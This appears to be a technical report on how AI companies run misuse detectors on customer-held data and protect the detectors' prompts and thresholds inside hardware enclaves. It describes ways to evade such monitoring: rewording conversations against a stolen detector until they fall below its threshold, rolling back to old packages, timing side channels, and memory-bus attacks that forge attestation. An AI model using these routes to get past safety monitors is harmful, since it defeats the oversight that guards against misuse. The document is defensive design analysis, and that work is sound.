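OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. According to The Next Web, The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic customers who disliked the 30-day rule.

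In its zero-retention form, the customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a second form, in which it stores the content encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff do not have. The preview does not specify where the analysis runs, and refers only to "automated systems" that use the content wherever it is stored.

When these systems find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only its category and severity, which it uses to decide whether to act against the account. This is unusual because the customer being monitored learns more about each alert than OpenAI, which owns the detector. The full alert can also reveal some of the detection logic, even if the detector itself stays hidden.

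Customers can investigate an alert using the information in their own systems, and can choose to send OpenAI relevant material if they want to appeal. Without that material, OpenAI has little to judge by, since a category and a severity don't show whether a flagged conversation was an attack or an authorised security test. But customers can leave out anything damaging. Those who think the detector made a mistake will also ask what triggered it, which the owner of a secret threshold would rather not reveal. OpenAI had given few details on how the system would handle false positives, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* (2026). OpenAI engineer Tetali has listed appeals, incidents and software updates among the challenges of such systems.

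The promise that staff see no content has one exception. US law requires OpenAI to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so the company keeps images flagged as such for manual review even under zero data retention.

### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

The day after OpenAI's preview, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic wrote on X that his company had reached "the same solution". According to The Stack, a technology news site, he described a system in which the customer owns the infrastructure that holds the data, and monitoring happens through "automated systems we provide to you". Anthropic announced the system in September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and opened a public beta on 23 November.

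Customers now keep the records in their own cloud storage account and control the encryption keys, access policies and audit log. They still have to keep prompts and responses for 30 days, according to Metz.

A customer can hold the keys to the store and still be unable to read everything in it. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reports from Anthropic's documentation that the records can include prompts, responses and the model's reasoning, in a protected format that the customer's team cannot read directly. Anthropic is therefore prepared to withhold some information from customers inside their own storage. However, the protection Exame describes covers records of conversations, not the detector's prompts and thresholds used to judge them.

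Automated systems scan a rolling window of traffic for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen credentials. An alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains the harm category, the case status and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts, according to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026). The customer's security team reviews those transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. On the Claude Platform, it has seven calendar days to respond.

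Two accounts of what Anthropic receives differ somewhat, though both can be true. In September, Anthropic wrote that flags "go directly to the customer" and that no review by its own employees was required. In November, Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for the company's most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would also get an alert, but without access to the related data. Anthropic's alert matters because, if the customer is a front for the attackers, an alert sent only to the customer would warn only the attackers.

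Neither the announcement nor the press accounts of the beta describe a formal appeal. The seven-day response partly serves as one, since a security team can use it to report that a flag was mistaken. Anthropic would then have to trust the customer's report or ask to see the transcript.

Abdullahi reports that the documentation also excludes some data from EFS, including files that customers upload through a separate interface, the results of batch jobs and the session data of Claude Managed Agents. A company that uses these features will have some conversations in its own storage and others elsewhere. If Anthropic wants the same detector to read all of them, it may have to run copies in several places and protect each one.

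### Private Intelligence and Private Inference

At its DevDay event on 29 September, OpenAI introduced Private Intelligence, a package for businesses that combines Private Safety Processing with a new service called Private Inference. On 25 November, chief executive Sam Altman announced that a small group of customers had begun testing Private Inference.

*OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes a service that keeps prompts and responses encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". The data are therefore on hardware that OpenAI provides, and the protection is meant to keep out OpenAI's own engineers. *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, adds that OpenAI had not yet disclosed how it implements the service. The reports on the test do not explain who holds the keys. For safety checks,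 they refer back to Private Safety Processing, and they mention no separate signal or appeals procedure.

Private Inference uses confidential computing to protect customers' text. Private Safety Processing shares its brand but may not run in an enclave. OpenAI's August preview of Private Safety Processing mentioned encryption and automated systems, but not enclaves or attestation.

If prompts can be read only inside isolated hardware, a detector that reads them must either run inside such hardware or receive the text from it. Customers who want to inspect any software that reads their prompts will then have reason to ask to inspect the detector too.

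### Where the detector meets the data

*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that anyone who sends private data to an AI service should find out where the service stores it, how long it keeps it and what it does with it. The owner of a secret detector needs to know whose machine runs the detector. Stored conversations can stay encrypted for weeks, but they must be in readable form while the detector processes them, and its prompts and thresholds are in use on the same machine at that time.

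Suppose a developer sends the three-score detector to a bank as an ordinary program, to run on the bank's servers alongside the stored conversations. A bank administrator who plans to use an AI agent to steal credentials can read the prompts, the weights and the threshold of 0.70 from the program's memory, even if the file on disk is encrypted.

He can copy the program to another machine and run it without reading the numbers. If a draft of his planned conversation scores 0.71, he can reword it until it scores 0.69 and only then send it to the real model. He can make thousands of attempts this way without the developer learning of the failed ones and without risk to his account. Letting him have a working copy is therefore nearly as bad as leaking everything in it.

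An enclave on the bank's server would prevent most of this. The program would receive its secrets only after attestation, the administrator could not read them in memory, and the encrypted file would be useless on another machine. The administrator could still submit invented conversations to the enclave, unless it accepted only records signed by the developer's service. He could also keep the detector from seeing the conversations that matter, by withholding them or switching the enclave off, though its logic would stay secret.

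Most customers are not adversaries. Both companies limit these arrangements to eligible organisations, and a bank wants to know about stolen credentials at least as much as Anthropic does. But the detector monitors everyone who uses the customer's account, including the customer's server administrators, and a few of those people may be the ones it is meant to catch.

It is doubtful that any customer is in this bank's position, although Douglas's phrase about systems "we provide to you" could describe software that the customer runs. Help Net Security quotes a security chief at Wells Fargo as saying that Wells Fargo keeps custody of its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". In Turow's description, the cloud service runs the software, as happens on Bedrock. Anthropic also warns customers that their cloud provider may charge them for data egress, the transfer of data out of storage,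 which suggests that at least some records travel to the detector. For OpenAI, the best clue comes from the week of the August preview. OpenAI's *pacing our model development* says that the company's systems can analyse the content and then "discard the data after analysis", a promise that makes most sense if those systems hold a temporary copy.

The customer probably keeps the data but not the detector. If so, Amazon is best placed to read Anthropic's detection logic on Bedrock, and the customer would have to study it from the outside like any other user.

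The customer would have one advantage over other users, however. EFS lets customers configure audit logging for their storage, and the log can record each time the monitoring software reads a file and how old the file was. A customer might be able to use this to estimate the length of the monitoring window. Help Net Security pointed out in September that Anthropic had not published that length, which would matter to an attacker who wanted to space out suspicious requests. Turow has since told Metz that the software makes "occasional 15-minute scans", so part of the schedule is no longer secret. An enclave would not hide the software's file reads, because they happen in storage that belongs to the customer.

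### What the companies have published about protecting the logic

OpenAI and Anthropic both explain at some length how they protect the customer's text, but neither OpenAI's August preview nor Anthropic's September announcement mentions an enclave or any protection for detection prompts, scoring weights or thresholds. The companies may protect these well without advertising it, since customers are buying privacy for themselves and have no particular interest in keeping the detector secret. Still, these documents don't support the claim that either company runs its cross-request detectors in confidential computing hardware.

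OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September, when the rollout began. In August, The Next Web wrote that until the paper appeared, nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim that the system traces patterns without anyone at the company reading the conversations. Neither Faisal nor *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* mentions the paper when covering the November test, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has published it. To show who could learn the detector's internals, the paper would have to identify the machine that runs the analysis and state whether that machine's administrator can read the detection logic.

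Anthropic's nearest equivalent is the product documentation for EFS. Exame and Abdullahi report its details on storage, encryption keys, alerts and excluded features, but none on how Anthropic keeps its detection logic from the cloud companies that run it.

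## How a detector is loaded and run inside an enclave

*Confidential Inference Systems*, a June 2025 white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains how to run an AI model on someone else's machine without letting the machine's owner read it. The design is meant to protect model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and the paper does not discuss detectors. Most of the procedure also works for a detector's prompts and thresholds, but some of it needs changing.

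The design involves three parties. The model owner wants to hide the weights, the data owner wants to hide the input and output text, and the service provider supplies the machines. Each treats the other two as possible adversaries. For a detector, the developer is the model owner, the customer whose conversations the detector reads is the data owner, and the host is the service provider. If a customer such as a bank runs the detector on its own servers, it is both data owner and service provider.

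### From encrypted file to safety signal

Suppose the developer of the three-score detector, whose threshold is 0.70, wants to run it on a cloud company's machine.

The developer puts the prompts, classifier, weights and threshold into one package and encrypts it with a random key, called the data key. A key service, which stores keys and applies rules about who may use them, holds a second key that encrypts the data key. The developer can then store the encrypted package and the encrypted data key in ordinary cloud storage.

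The host starts an enclave from a public program called the loader, which fetches a package, decrypts it and applies it to conversations. The loader contains no secrets. The hardware measures the loader as it starts. The loader then generates a new pair of keys, a public one for encrypting messages and a private one for decrypting them. The private key stays in the enclave, and the hardware signs a statement containing the public key and the measurement.

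The loader sends this statement and the encrypted data key to the key service, which checks the signature, the measurement and the nonce. If all three are right, the service decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can decrypt it. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes the same sequence of evidence, validation and key release.

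Once the loader has decrypted the package, the detector is ready to receive conversations. The customer's software can send them to the host, which decrypts them, and so can read them, before passing them to the enclave. Alternatively, the customer's software can check the enclave's attestation and encrypt each conversation so that only the enclave can read it. The detector's secrets stay in the enclave either way.

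If a conversation scores 0.71, for example, the enclave encrypts a short safety signal, such as "credential theft, high severity", and sends it to the developer. The scores, the total and the judging model's reasoning stay inside the enclave.

| Step | What the host can see | What happens if the step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting the package | An unreadable file and its size | A readable copy left in a backup makes the later steps pointless |
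| Starting the loader | The whole loader program | The detector does not run |
| Signing the measurement | The signed statement, which it can pass on but not forge | The key service has no evidence and sends no key |
| Releasing the key | The time of the request and an unreadable reply | A correct refusal leaves the package encrypted; a badly written rule could give the host the key |
| Decrypting the package | Encrypted memory and a busy processor | The detector cannot start |
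| Receiving a conversation | Its time and size, and its text if the host decrypts it | The detector misses the conversation |
| Sending the signal | The time and size of the message | The developer gets no alert |

Cohere's *Security Model* acknowledges that outsiders can observe the timing and size of messages in its encrypted service, and that the infrastructure operator can stop or restart the enclave. If a detector sends a message only when it flags something, the operator can learn each decision without decrypting anything. Message size can also reveal information about a detector. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026), a security review of the enclaves in which Meta runs AI features on WhatsApp messages, includes unmasked output size among its findings. A detector can avoid revealing its decisions in these ways by sending a message of the same length after every conversation,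 whether or not it flags anything. If it also numbers the messages, the developer can use gaps in the numbering to detect missing ones.

Most failures in the table keep the detector's logic secret but stop the detector from working. In Cohere's service, a workload that doesn't match the approved measurements gets no token, and the connection fails. A developer who adopts the same rule for a detector must also decide whether the AI model keeps answering while the detector is down. If the model keeps answering, the host can switch off monitoring by making attestation fail, but if it stops, a hardware fault can stop the whole service. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post that accompanied the white paper, mentions the stricter option as a possible future safeguard, in which the model would need a safety classifier's signature to run.

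### Who holds the key

The most convenient key service is the one the cloud company offers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account with the cloud company could edit the key service's rules and decrypt the secrets without attacking the enclave. The cloud company could technically do the same. A developer who wants to hide a detector from Amazon, for example, should not keep the key in Amazon's key service.

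The developer can instead run a key service on its own machine, but must secure the connection and write the attestation checks correctly, which is difficult. A third option is to generate the key inside the enclave and never let it out. According to the white paper, RAND's security standards effectively require this for the most dangerous models. Keeping the key inside is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage and would lose the key when they restart. It would also add little protection for a detector, because the people who write its prompts already know them. The developer's own key service therefore seems the best fit.

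Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline until someone needs it. Logging suits a detector because an unexpected request for the key may be the first sign of an attack. Keeping the service offline is less practical if the developer changes the detector every few days.

### From model weights to prompts and thresholds

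Encryption, attestation and key release work the same way whatever the package contains. The main difference between model weights and a detector's prompt or threshold is size. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more, so stealing them means moving a very large file, and Anthropic limits outgoing traffic from servers that hold readable weights. Such a limit would not protect a four-character threshold and would do little to protect a 281-line prompt. One careless error message could reveal the threshold, so the loader's code needs an even stricter audit than it would for weights.

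The white paper requires the loader's source code to be open to audit by all the parties. The model owner and the service provider can share it between themselves, or they can publish it so that the data owner can check it too. The parties also need evidence that the compiled program matches the source, since whoever compiles it could add a function that leaks secrets. There are three ways to get this evidence:

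- Each party compiles the program independently and compares the results. This requires a fully reproducible build, in which the same source always produces an identical file, from the compiled program to the finished enclave image.
- Analysts compare the compiled program with its source, using specialised tools.
- The parties rely on a program that an outside organisation or an open-source project has built and vouched for.

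Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclave images were not reproducible, which made independent review harder. Build tools also need protection. A 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showed that developers were downloading enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them with malicious versions.

A customer learns less from an audit of the loader when the package contains prompts than when it contains only weights, because a prompt gives the judging model instructions that the auditor can't read. If the safety signal had a free-text field, a hidden prompt could instruct the model to copy passwords from the conversation into it. The loader can prevent this by accepting only a category and a severity from fixed lists. With five categories and ten severities, there are 50 possible signals, so the signal for each conversation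 can carry less than six bits of information. An auditor can check that restriction without seeing the prompt.

The package should also contain no executable code, or the loader's measurement will no longer determine what runs. Trail of Bits reported that WhatsApp's servers loaded models from "pickle" files, a Python format that can run code when a program opens it. If a detector needs extra code, the developer could have the loader accept only programs signed by a secure build server after several engineers have reviewed them, as in Anthropic's post.

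*Confidential Inference Systems* is still only a design. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for confidential AI, criticises it as a high-level overview with no deployable implementation. Anthropic's post also calls the work an early sketch. Similar components exist in products. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) covers a package loader, attested connections and confidential hardware from AMD and NVIDIA, but that system is meant to protect users' messages, not a detector.

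The closest precedent is SafeBricks, a 2018 research system that ran network filters such as firewalls inside enclaves on cloud machines. The company selling a filter wants to protect its rules, and the customer renting it wants to protect its traffic. SafeBricks kept the rules secret from both the customer and the cloud company, which is what a detector's owner wants for prompts and thresholds. However, a network filter is far smaller than a judging model and does not need a graphics processor.

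### Judging models on graphics processors

A graphics processor is separate from the main processor and has its own memory. If the enclave covered only the main processor, the judging prompt would be exposed once it was sent to the graphics processor.

Some graphics processors natively support confidential computing, so they can isolate their own memory, turn off debugging and sign their own attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to use them. In the first, the graphics processor holds the only decryption key, and the main processor passes along data it cannot read. In the second, an enclave on the main processor decrypts the data, processes it and encrypts it again for the graphics processor.

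Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes the two-enclave arrangement on NVIDIA hardware. The main processor's enclave encrypts everything before sending it to the graphics processor, where hardware firewalls block the host from a protected region of memory. This suits the three-score detector because the judging model can run on the graphics processor while the weighted sum and the comparison with 0.70 stay on the main processor.

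If the GPU has no native support for confidential computing, the developer can attach it to an enclave on the CPU. Hardware controls can reserve the GPU for the enclave, or the whole virtual machine can serve as the enclave. In both cases, data travels unencrypted between the CPU and GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach "is not airtight".

Anthropic was working on something similar in 2025 because not all AI chips fully supported confidential computing. It planned to rely on its cloud providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. That may be acceptable for protecting weights from outside thieves, but it doesn't work if the detector must be kept secret from the cloud company. Google pairs AMD enclaves with a hardened version of the platform for TPUs, its own AI chips. *OpenPcc* argues that outsiders would struggle to verify Google's assurances because the software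 is closed.

A model can also be divided between an enclave and an ordinary graphics processor. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the enclave sends out only the multiplications that involve the model's weights. The enclave adds a random mask to each number before sending it. If the number is 5, the mask is 20 and the weight is 3, the graphics processor receives 25 and returns 75. The enclave then subtracts the mask's contribution of 60 (20 × 3) to get the right answer, 15. In the paper's tests, attackers could reconstruct 1.34% of the text's tokens (words or parts of words) on average, down from more than 97.5% without masking.

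In this scheme the cloud company holds the weights, so a classifier would not stay secret from it. But the scheme might hide a secret prompt given to a public judging model such as gpt-oss-safeguard. Huang and colleagues assume that the company follows the protocol, and they build the masks from a matrix that the company also has. The scheme would need independent review before a developer relied on it to protect the prompt from a hostile host.

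### What the protection costs in speed

Running a model in an enclave usually slows it only modestly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports tests of Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters in Intel TDX and SGX enclaves on ordinary processors. Throughput fell by less than 10% and latency (waiting time) rose by less than 20% across a range of batch sizes and input lengths. On NVIDIA H100 graphics processors in confidential mode, throughput fell by 4–8%. A judging model that handled 1,000 conversations an hour on an unprotected H100 would handle roughly 920 to 960 in confidential mode.

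The penalty on the H100 shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200, where every input and output needs extra copies between protected and unprotected memory. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) also traces the bottleneck on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to the protected data path rather than the graphics processor. In a supplementary test with a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on an H200, confidential mode removed the usual benefit of asynchronous scheduling, which prepares upcoming work while the chip is still busy.

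A detector's slowdown therefore depends on how it works. A judge that grades finished sessions can process long transcripts in large batches, which keeps the relative slowdown small. One that must approve an agent's next action may have to handle each request immediately, in small batches, and will probably slow down more.

Many speed tests also leave out the time it takes to start the enclave. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) covers seven models on a server with eight B200 chips, but doesn't measure attestation or start-up time. Switching models can also take longer in confidential mode, according to earlier work cited in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026), which tests Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on one H100. These delays matter little for a detector that runs for weeks, but more for one that restarts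 often or shares a chip with other models.

### A small classifier or a large judge

The choice of processor can affect speed far more than the enclave does. *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (2025) compares GPUs outside an enclave with CPUs inside TDX. For models of about 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the GPUs were on average about nine times as fast. Models of 14 billion parameters slowed down markedly on the CPUs. The smaller models ran faster inside TDX than on the same kind of CPU without it. Encryption doesn't speed up a program, so the two set-ups probably differed in other ways.

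A small trained classifier can avoid the problem by running in an enclave on the main processor, so there is no graphics processor to protect. It may also be more accurate. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* states that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its judging models, which can also need a lot of time and computing power. However, a judging model is easier to update than a trained classifier.

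A larger judge model is not necessarily better. In OpenAI's report, the 20-billion-parameter and 120-billion-parameter versions of gpt-oss-safeguard both had an F1 score of 82.9% on a moderation test from 2022. F1 combines missed violations and false alarms into one number, and 100% is perfect. On the ToxicChat test, the smaller version scored 79.9% and the larger 79.3%. These tests cover ordinary harmful content, so the larger model could still be worth the extra compute on long agent sessions.

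Developers can combine the two types. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes three layers of monitoring at OpenAI. Activation probes look for patterns in the monitored model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. Reviewer models and investigative agents could run in a separate enclave that receives the text. A probe needs the model's internal data, so it must run beside the model or receive a copy. If the model runs outside an enclave, a probe beside it is also exposed to the host.

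### Updates and rollback

A developer may want to change a threshold soon after a missed attack. If the threshold is part of the measured configuration, each change produces a new measurement that the key service and everyone else who checks it must approve. Including the threshold can also reveal it, because a host that knows the rest of the configuration can calculate the measurement for each of the 101 two-decimal thresholds from 0.00 to 1.00 and see which one matches.

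Keeping the threshold in the encrypted package solves both problems, because the developer can replace the package without changing the loader or its measurement. But the measurement then no longer identifies the threshold, so anyone who wants to know which version of the detector ran needs other evidence.

The host can also roll back an encrypted package to an older version. Suppose the developer lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70, but the host gives the loader the old package. The conversation that scores 0.71 then passes again. Attestation still succeeds because the loader is genuine.

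The developer can prevent this by using a new data key for each version and having the key service refuse requests for old keys. But an enclave already running the old version still has its key. The loader should therefore request permission from the key service again at short intervals, perhaps every hour, and stop if it gets no reply. The interval limits how long an outdated detector can run.

Old loaders are more dangerous than old thresholds. If the developer retires a loader because of a security flaw but leaves its measurement on the approved list, an attacker can start that loader, obtain the key and use the flaw to read the secrets. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack. The developer can prevent it by removing the old measurement from the list.

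The processor's firmware can be out of date too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says researchers have shown how to extract encryption keys from older versions of AMD's SEV-SNP firmware. WhatsApp's app could have accepted a system running old firmware as an updated one. Meta fixed this by checking the version against a certificate signed by AMD and requiring a minimum version. Trail of Bits also found that the signed reports contained no timestamp or random value (nonce) from the app, so the app could not verify that a report was recent. A detector's key service needs to check both the firmware version and the nonce before it releases a key.

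### Debugging and logs

An enclave is designed to stop engineers from logging in to inspect a detector's scores after a mistake, as they could on an ordinary server. Many enclaves offer a debug mode that restores this access, but a host could use it to read the detector's threshold. The key service should therefore not send real keys to an enclave in debug mode. Engineers can still use debug mode with invented conversations and a package that contains no secrets.

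Logs need similar care. According to sysdesign-wiki, a site that collects notes on system design, Meta's approach for WhatsApp lets only approved types of log line leave the enclave and prevents anyone from opening a remote command line, even from the host. For a detector, "classifier timed out" would be a safe line to approve, but anyone who read "Total 0.698, below threshold" would learn that the threshold is above 0.698.

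The developer can investigate some mistakes on its own machines, where its prompt writers already have the detection logic. But to reproduce a false alarm, they usually need the conversation that caused it, or a similar one they write themselves if the customer's privacy terms don't let them see the original.

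## What an enclave leaves exposed

A detector's secrets can still leak after it passes every check at start-up. Someone with physical access to the machine may attack its hardware, and the host can observe when the detector runs and for how long. Users can learn about the detector from its decisions. Copies of its prompts and thresholds also exist outside the enclave, where the hardware does not protect them.

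### Attacks on the memory bus

In autumn 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on enclaves: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Each uses an interposer, a small device that sits between a server's processor and its memory.

The processor encrypts an enclave's memory, so a device that intercepts memory traffic sees only ciphertext. But current server processors encrypt deterministically: the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise a repeated value without decrypting it. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used such repetitions to recover secret keys. Another attack, Battering RAM, alters the traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), its interposer can switch from normal behaviour to redirecting protected addresses, which lets an attacker corrupt or replay encrypted memory.

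The equipment is cheap. Keysight (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for WireTap and Battering RAM. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says the device for it costs under 50 euros. Chuang and colleagues built their set-up from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of a comparable one at about $170,000.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
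|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical | Protected data, and a way to defeat attestation | Physical attacks fall outside the threat model |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | Physical | Protected data, and a way to defeat attestation | Little concern, because the attack needs physical access |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Physical, plus control of the operating system's kernel | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine | Advisories, but no planned mitigation |

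The stolen attestation keys matter most for a detector. Chuang and colleagues extracted one from an Intel machine with fully trusted, up-to-date status, and could then sign attestations for programs running without any protection. They also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, so the attack extends to the graphics processors that run large judging models. A forged attestation could pass all of a key service's checks, and the service would then send the detector's key to an unprotected machine. The attacker would not have to touch the server that runs the detector, because they could use a similar server of their own.

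SecurityWeek reports that Intel and AMD published advisories after TEE.fail, but SC Media reports that neither intends to issue mitigations. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the memory encryption on current processors with a microcode update. Its older SGX for personal computers resisted this kind of attack by varying the encryption on every write, but Intel gave that up on servers to raise protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Sakurai (2026) concludes in *TEE Anchor* that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic as of 2026.

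### When the customer owns the server

Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model is reasonable for a well-guarded data centre. To steal a rival's thresholds, a technician there would have to install a device unnoticed and, for TEE.fail, also compromise the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). If a bank runs the detector on its own server, an administrator may already have both kinds of access, and nobody outside the bank would see the server being opened. Hardware protection is therefore weakest on customers' own servers, where the developer has most reason to want it. RAND's security standards, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise them, call for enclaves protected against physical attacks for the most dangerous models. An ordinary server on a customer's premises would not meet that requirement today.

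The main remedy is to check who manages the machine. Every processor in the main enclave families has a unique identifier, and in Sakurai's design the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for that identifier. A key service compares the certificate with the attestation and rejects any machine the organisation hasn't certified. This stops an attacker who forges attestations on their own server. The check took about 5 milliseconds in tests on Intel processors.

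Intel's similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only Intel processors. AMD can issue special attestation keys to cloud companies. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, but adding a machine requires a majority vote and costly evidence, such as a witnessed inspection.

All of these schemes assume that the organisation is honest and guards its machines, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to them. If the bank is the suspect, a valid certificate showing that the server belongs to the bank doesn't help. The developer could run the detector on a cloud company's machines instead, but then the conversations would have to leave the bank, and the cloud company would have to be trusted. The developer could also give the bank a separate detector, with prompts and thresholds used nowhere else. A leak would then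 do less damage, but the developer would have to maintain two detectors.

### An attack that needs only software

A host's administrator can sometimes break an enclave without opening the machine. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP, using only administrative control of the host and its firmware. They ran their own code on the chip's security processor and extracted the root secret from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Anyone with that secret can sign a statement giving any firmware version, so a key service can no longer rely on a minimum-version requirement for that chip. A certificate of ownership doesn't help, because the attack works on a machine that never leaves the cloud company's data centre.

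AMD published a security brief on the part of the attack that runs unauthorised code. It replied that its expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary" on the part that extracts the secret, because the attacker must first exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That flaw is in code built permanently into the chip. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan processors. A developer can have its key service refuse these processors, but then it can't use older servers.

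More often, a software flaw leads to an update. StackWarp, another attack from 2026, could corrupt data or hijack programs inside AMD's protected virtual machines, and AMD has issued a fix. The developer then has to promptly raise the minimum version it accepts, and any host that hasn't updated loses its detector until it does.

### What the host can see from outside

Even if the hardware protections work, the host can observe some of the detector's behavior. Cohere lists the timing and size of messages, and which model a request calls, among the remaining risks in its encrypted service. If a detector has several components, seeing which ones are called can reveal part of its decision.

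OpenAI's internal system uses small classifiers to pass relevant content to a larger reasoning model. If a detector built this way ran its classifier on the main processor and its reasoning model on a graphics processor, whoever controls the host could see the graphics processor start work. They would then know that the classifier had found the conversation suspicious, even if the reasoning model later cleared it. Sending the developer a message of the same length after every conversation hides the final decision but not this intermediate step.

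To hide which conversations the classifier finds suspicious, the developer could send every conversation to the judging model. If the classifier normally passes on 20 conversations in 1,000, this gives the judging model 50 times as much work. Passing on another 80 chosen at random increases the work only fivefold, and the host sees 100 conversations go to the judging model without knowing which 20 looked suspicious. Processing conversations in large batches at fixed times also hides individual decisions, but it is too slow for a detector that must approve an agent's next action.

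Updates are visible too. If a new encrypted package arrives the day after an attack got through, the attacker may infer that the developer noticed. The developer can easily hide this by sending a package of the same size every week, whether or not anything has changed. An urgent fix would still stand out unless the developer held it for the next regular package.

Memory can leak finer detail. Shen and Qin cite CipherSteal, a 2025 attack that recovered the inputs of neural networks in enclaves from patterns in encrypted memory. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by a similar route, so a trained classifier in an enclave may be at risk too. Newer AMD processors hide the ciphertext from the host's software, but Chuang and colleagues bypassed this with their interposer and recovered signing keys from cryptographic code designed not to leak them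 through its timing. Hiding the ciphertext therefore helps against a cloud company's administrators but is not enough against someone with physical access.

### How much an answer can reveal

A detector's yes-or-no decision can reveal at most one bit of information to the people who receive it, and less when one answer is much more likely than the other. If a detector flags one conversation in a hundred, each decision carries about 0.08 bits on average.

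A secret with N equally likely values contains log₂ N bits. A threshold with two decimal places has 101 possible values, so it contains about 6.7 bits. If the three-score detector's weights also have two decimal places and must add up to 1, there are 5,151 possible sets, and the weights and threshold together contain just under 19 bits.

A prompt contains far more. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that English carries roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of a text from what came before. By that estimate, 2,000 characters contain about 2,000 bits, and Apollo's 281-line prompt would contain about 17,000 if its lines averaged 60 characters.

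The table gives the fewest answers that could identify each secret without a lucky guess. The last column assumes a safety signal with 50 possible values, from five categories and ten severities.

| Secret | Information | Yes-or-no answers | Signals with 50 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 6.7 bits | 7 | 2 |
| Three weights and the threshold | 19 bits | 19 | 4 |
| Prompt of 2,000 characters | About 2,000 bits | About 2,000 | About 355 |
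| Prompt of 281 lines | About 17,000 bits | About 17,000 | About 3,000 |

Real attackers would need more answers than this because they can't set a conversation's total directly, they would learn little new from many answers, and a judging model may give the same conversation different scores. Even so, the gap between the rows is wide enough that an owner should expect a persistent user to work out the approximate threshold, but can consider the exact text of a long prompt fairly safe.

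However, an evader rarely needs the exact text. Apollo's much shorter rewrite was almost as accurate as the original, so much of a prompt's wording has little effect on the detector's scores. Someone who can predict a detector's decisions already knows most of what he could learn from reading its prompt. To get a single harmful conversation through, he only needs to know how the detector treats similar conversations. Bicakci cites research in which outsiders extracted weights and training data from deployed models. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want defences against reverse-engineering as well as direct reading of memory.

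### Alerts that explain too much

Customers who monitor their own use need detailed alerts to act on what the detector finds. Suppose an agent copies a live payment key into a console log. An alert that reads "credential exposure, high severity" might leave the customer's security team to search a session of 400 messages. If the alert also includes the key's location, its live status and the fact that access to customer data raised the severity, the team can cancel the key within minutes. But the team also learns that the detector treats live and fake keys differently and takes customer data into account. By Shannon's estimate, a 300-character explanation can carry about 300 bits, the most that 300 yes-or-no answers could carry.

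OpenAI's Private Safety Processing gives customers the full alert. Tinfoil's *Security and Privacy FAQ* describes a chat service that runs in enclaves and releases much less detail. The service's safeguards check the model's responses inside the enclave and may send Tinfoil a violation flag and a conversation ID, but not the conversation. That may be enough to decide whether an account needs attention, but it's less useful to a security team that has to find out what went wrong.

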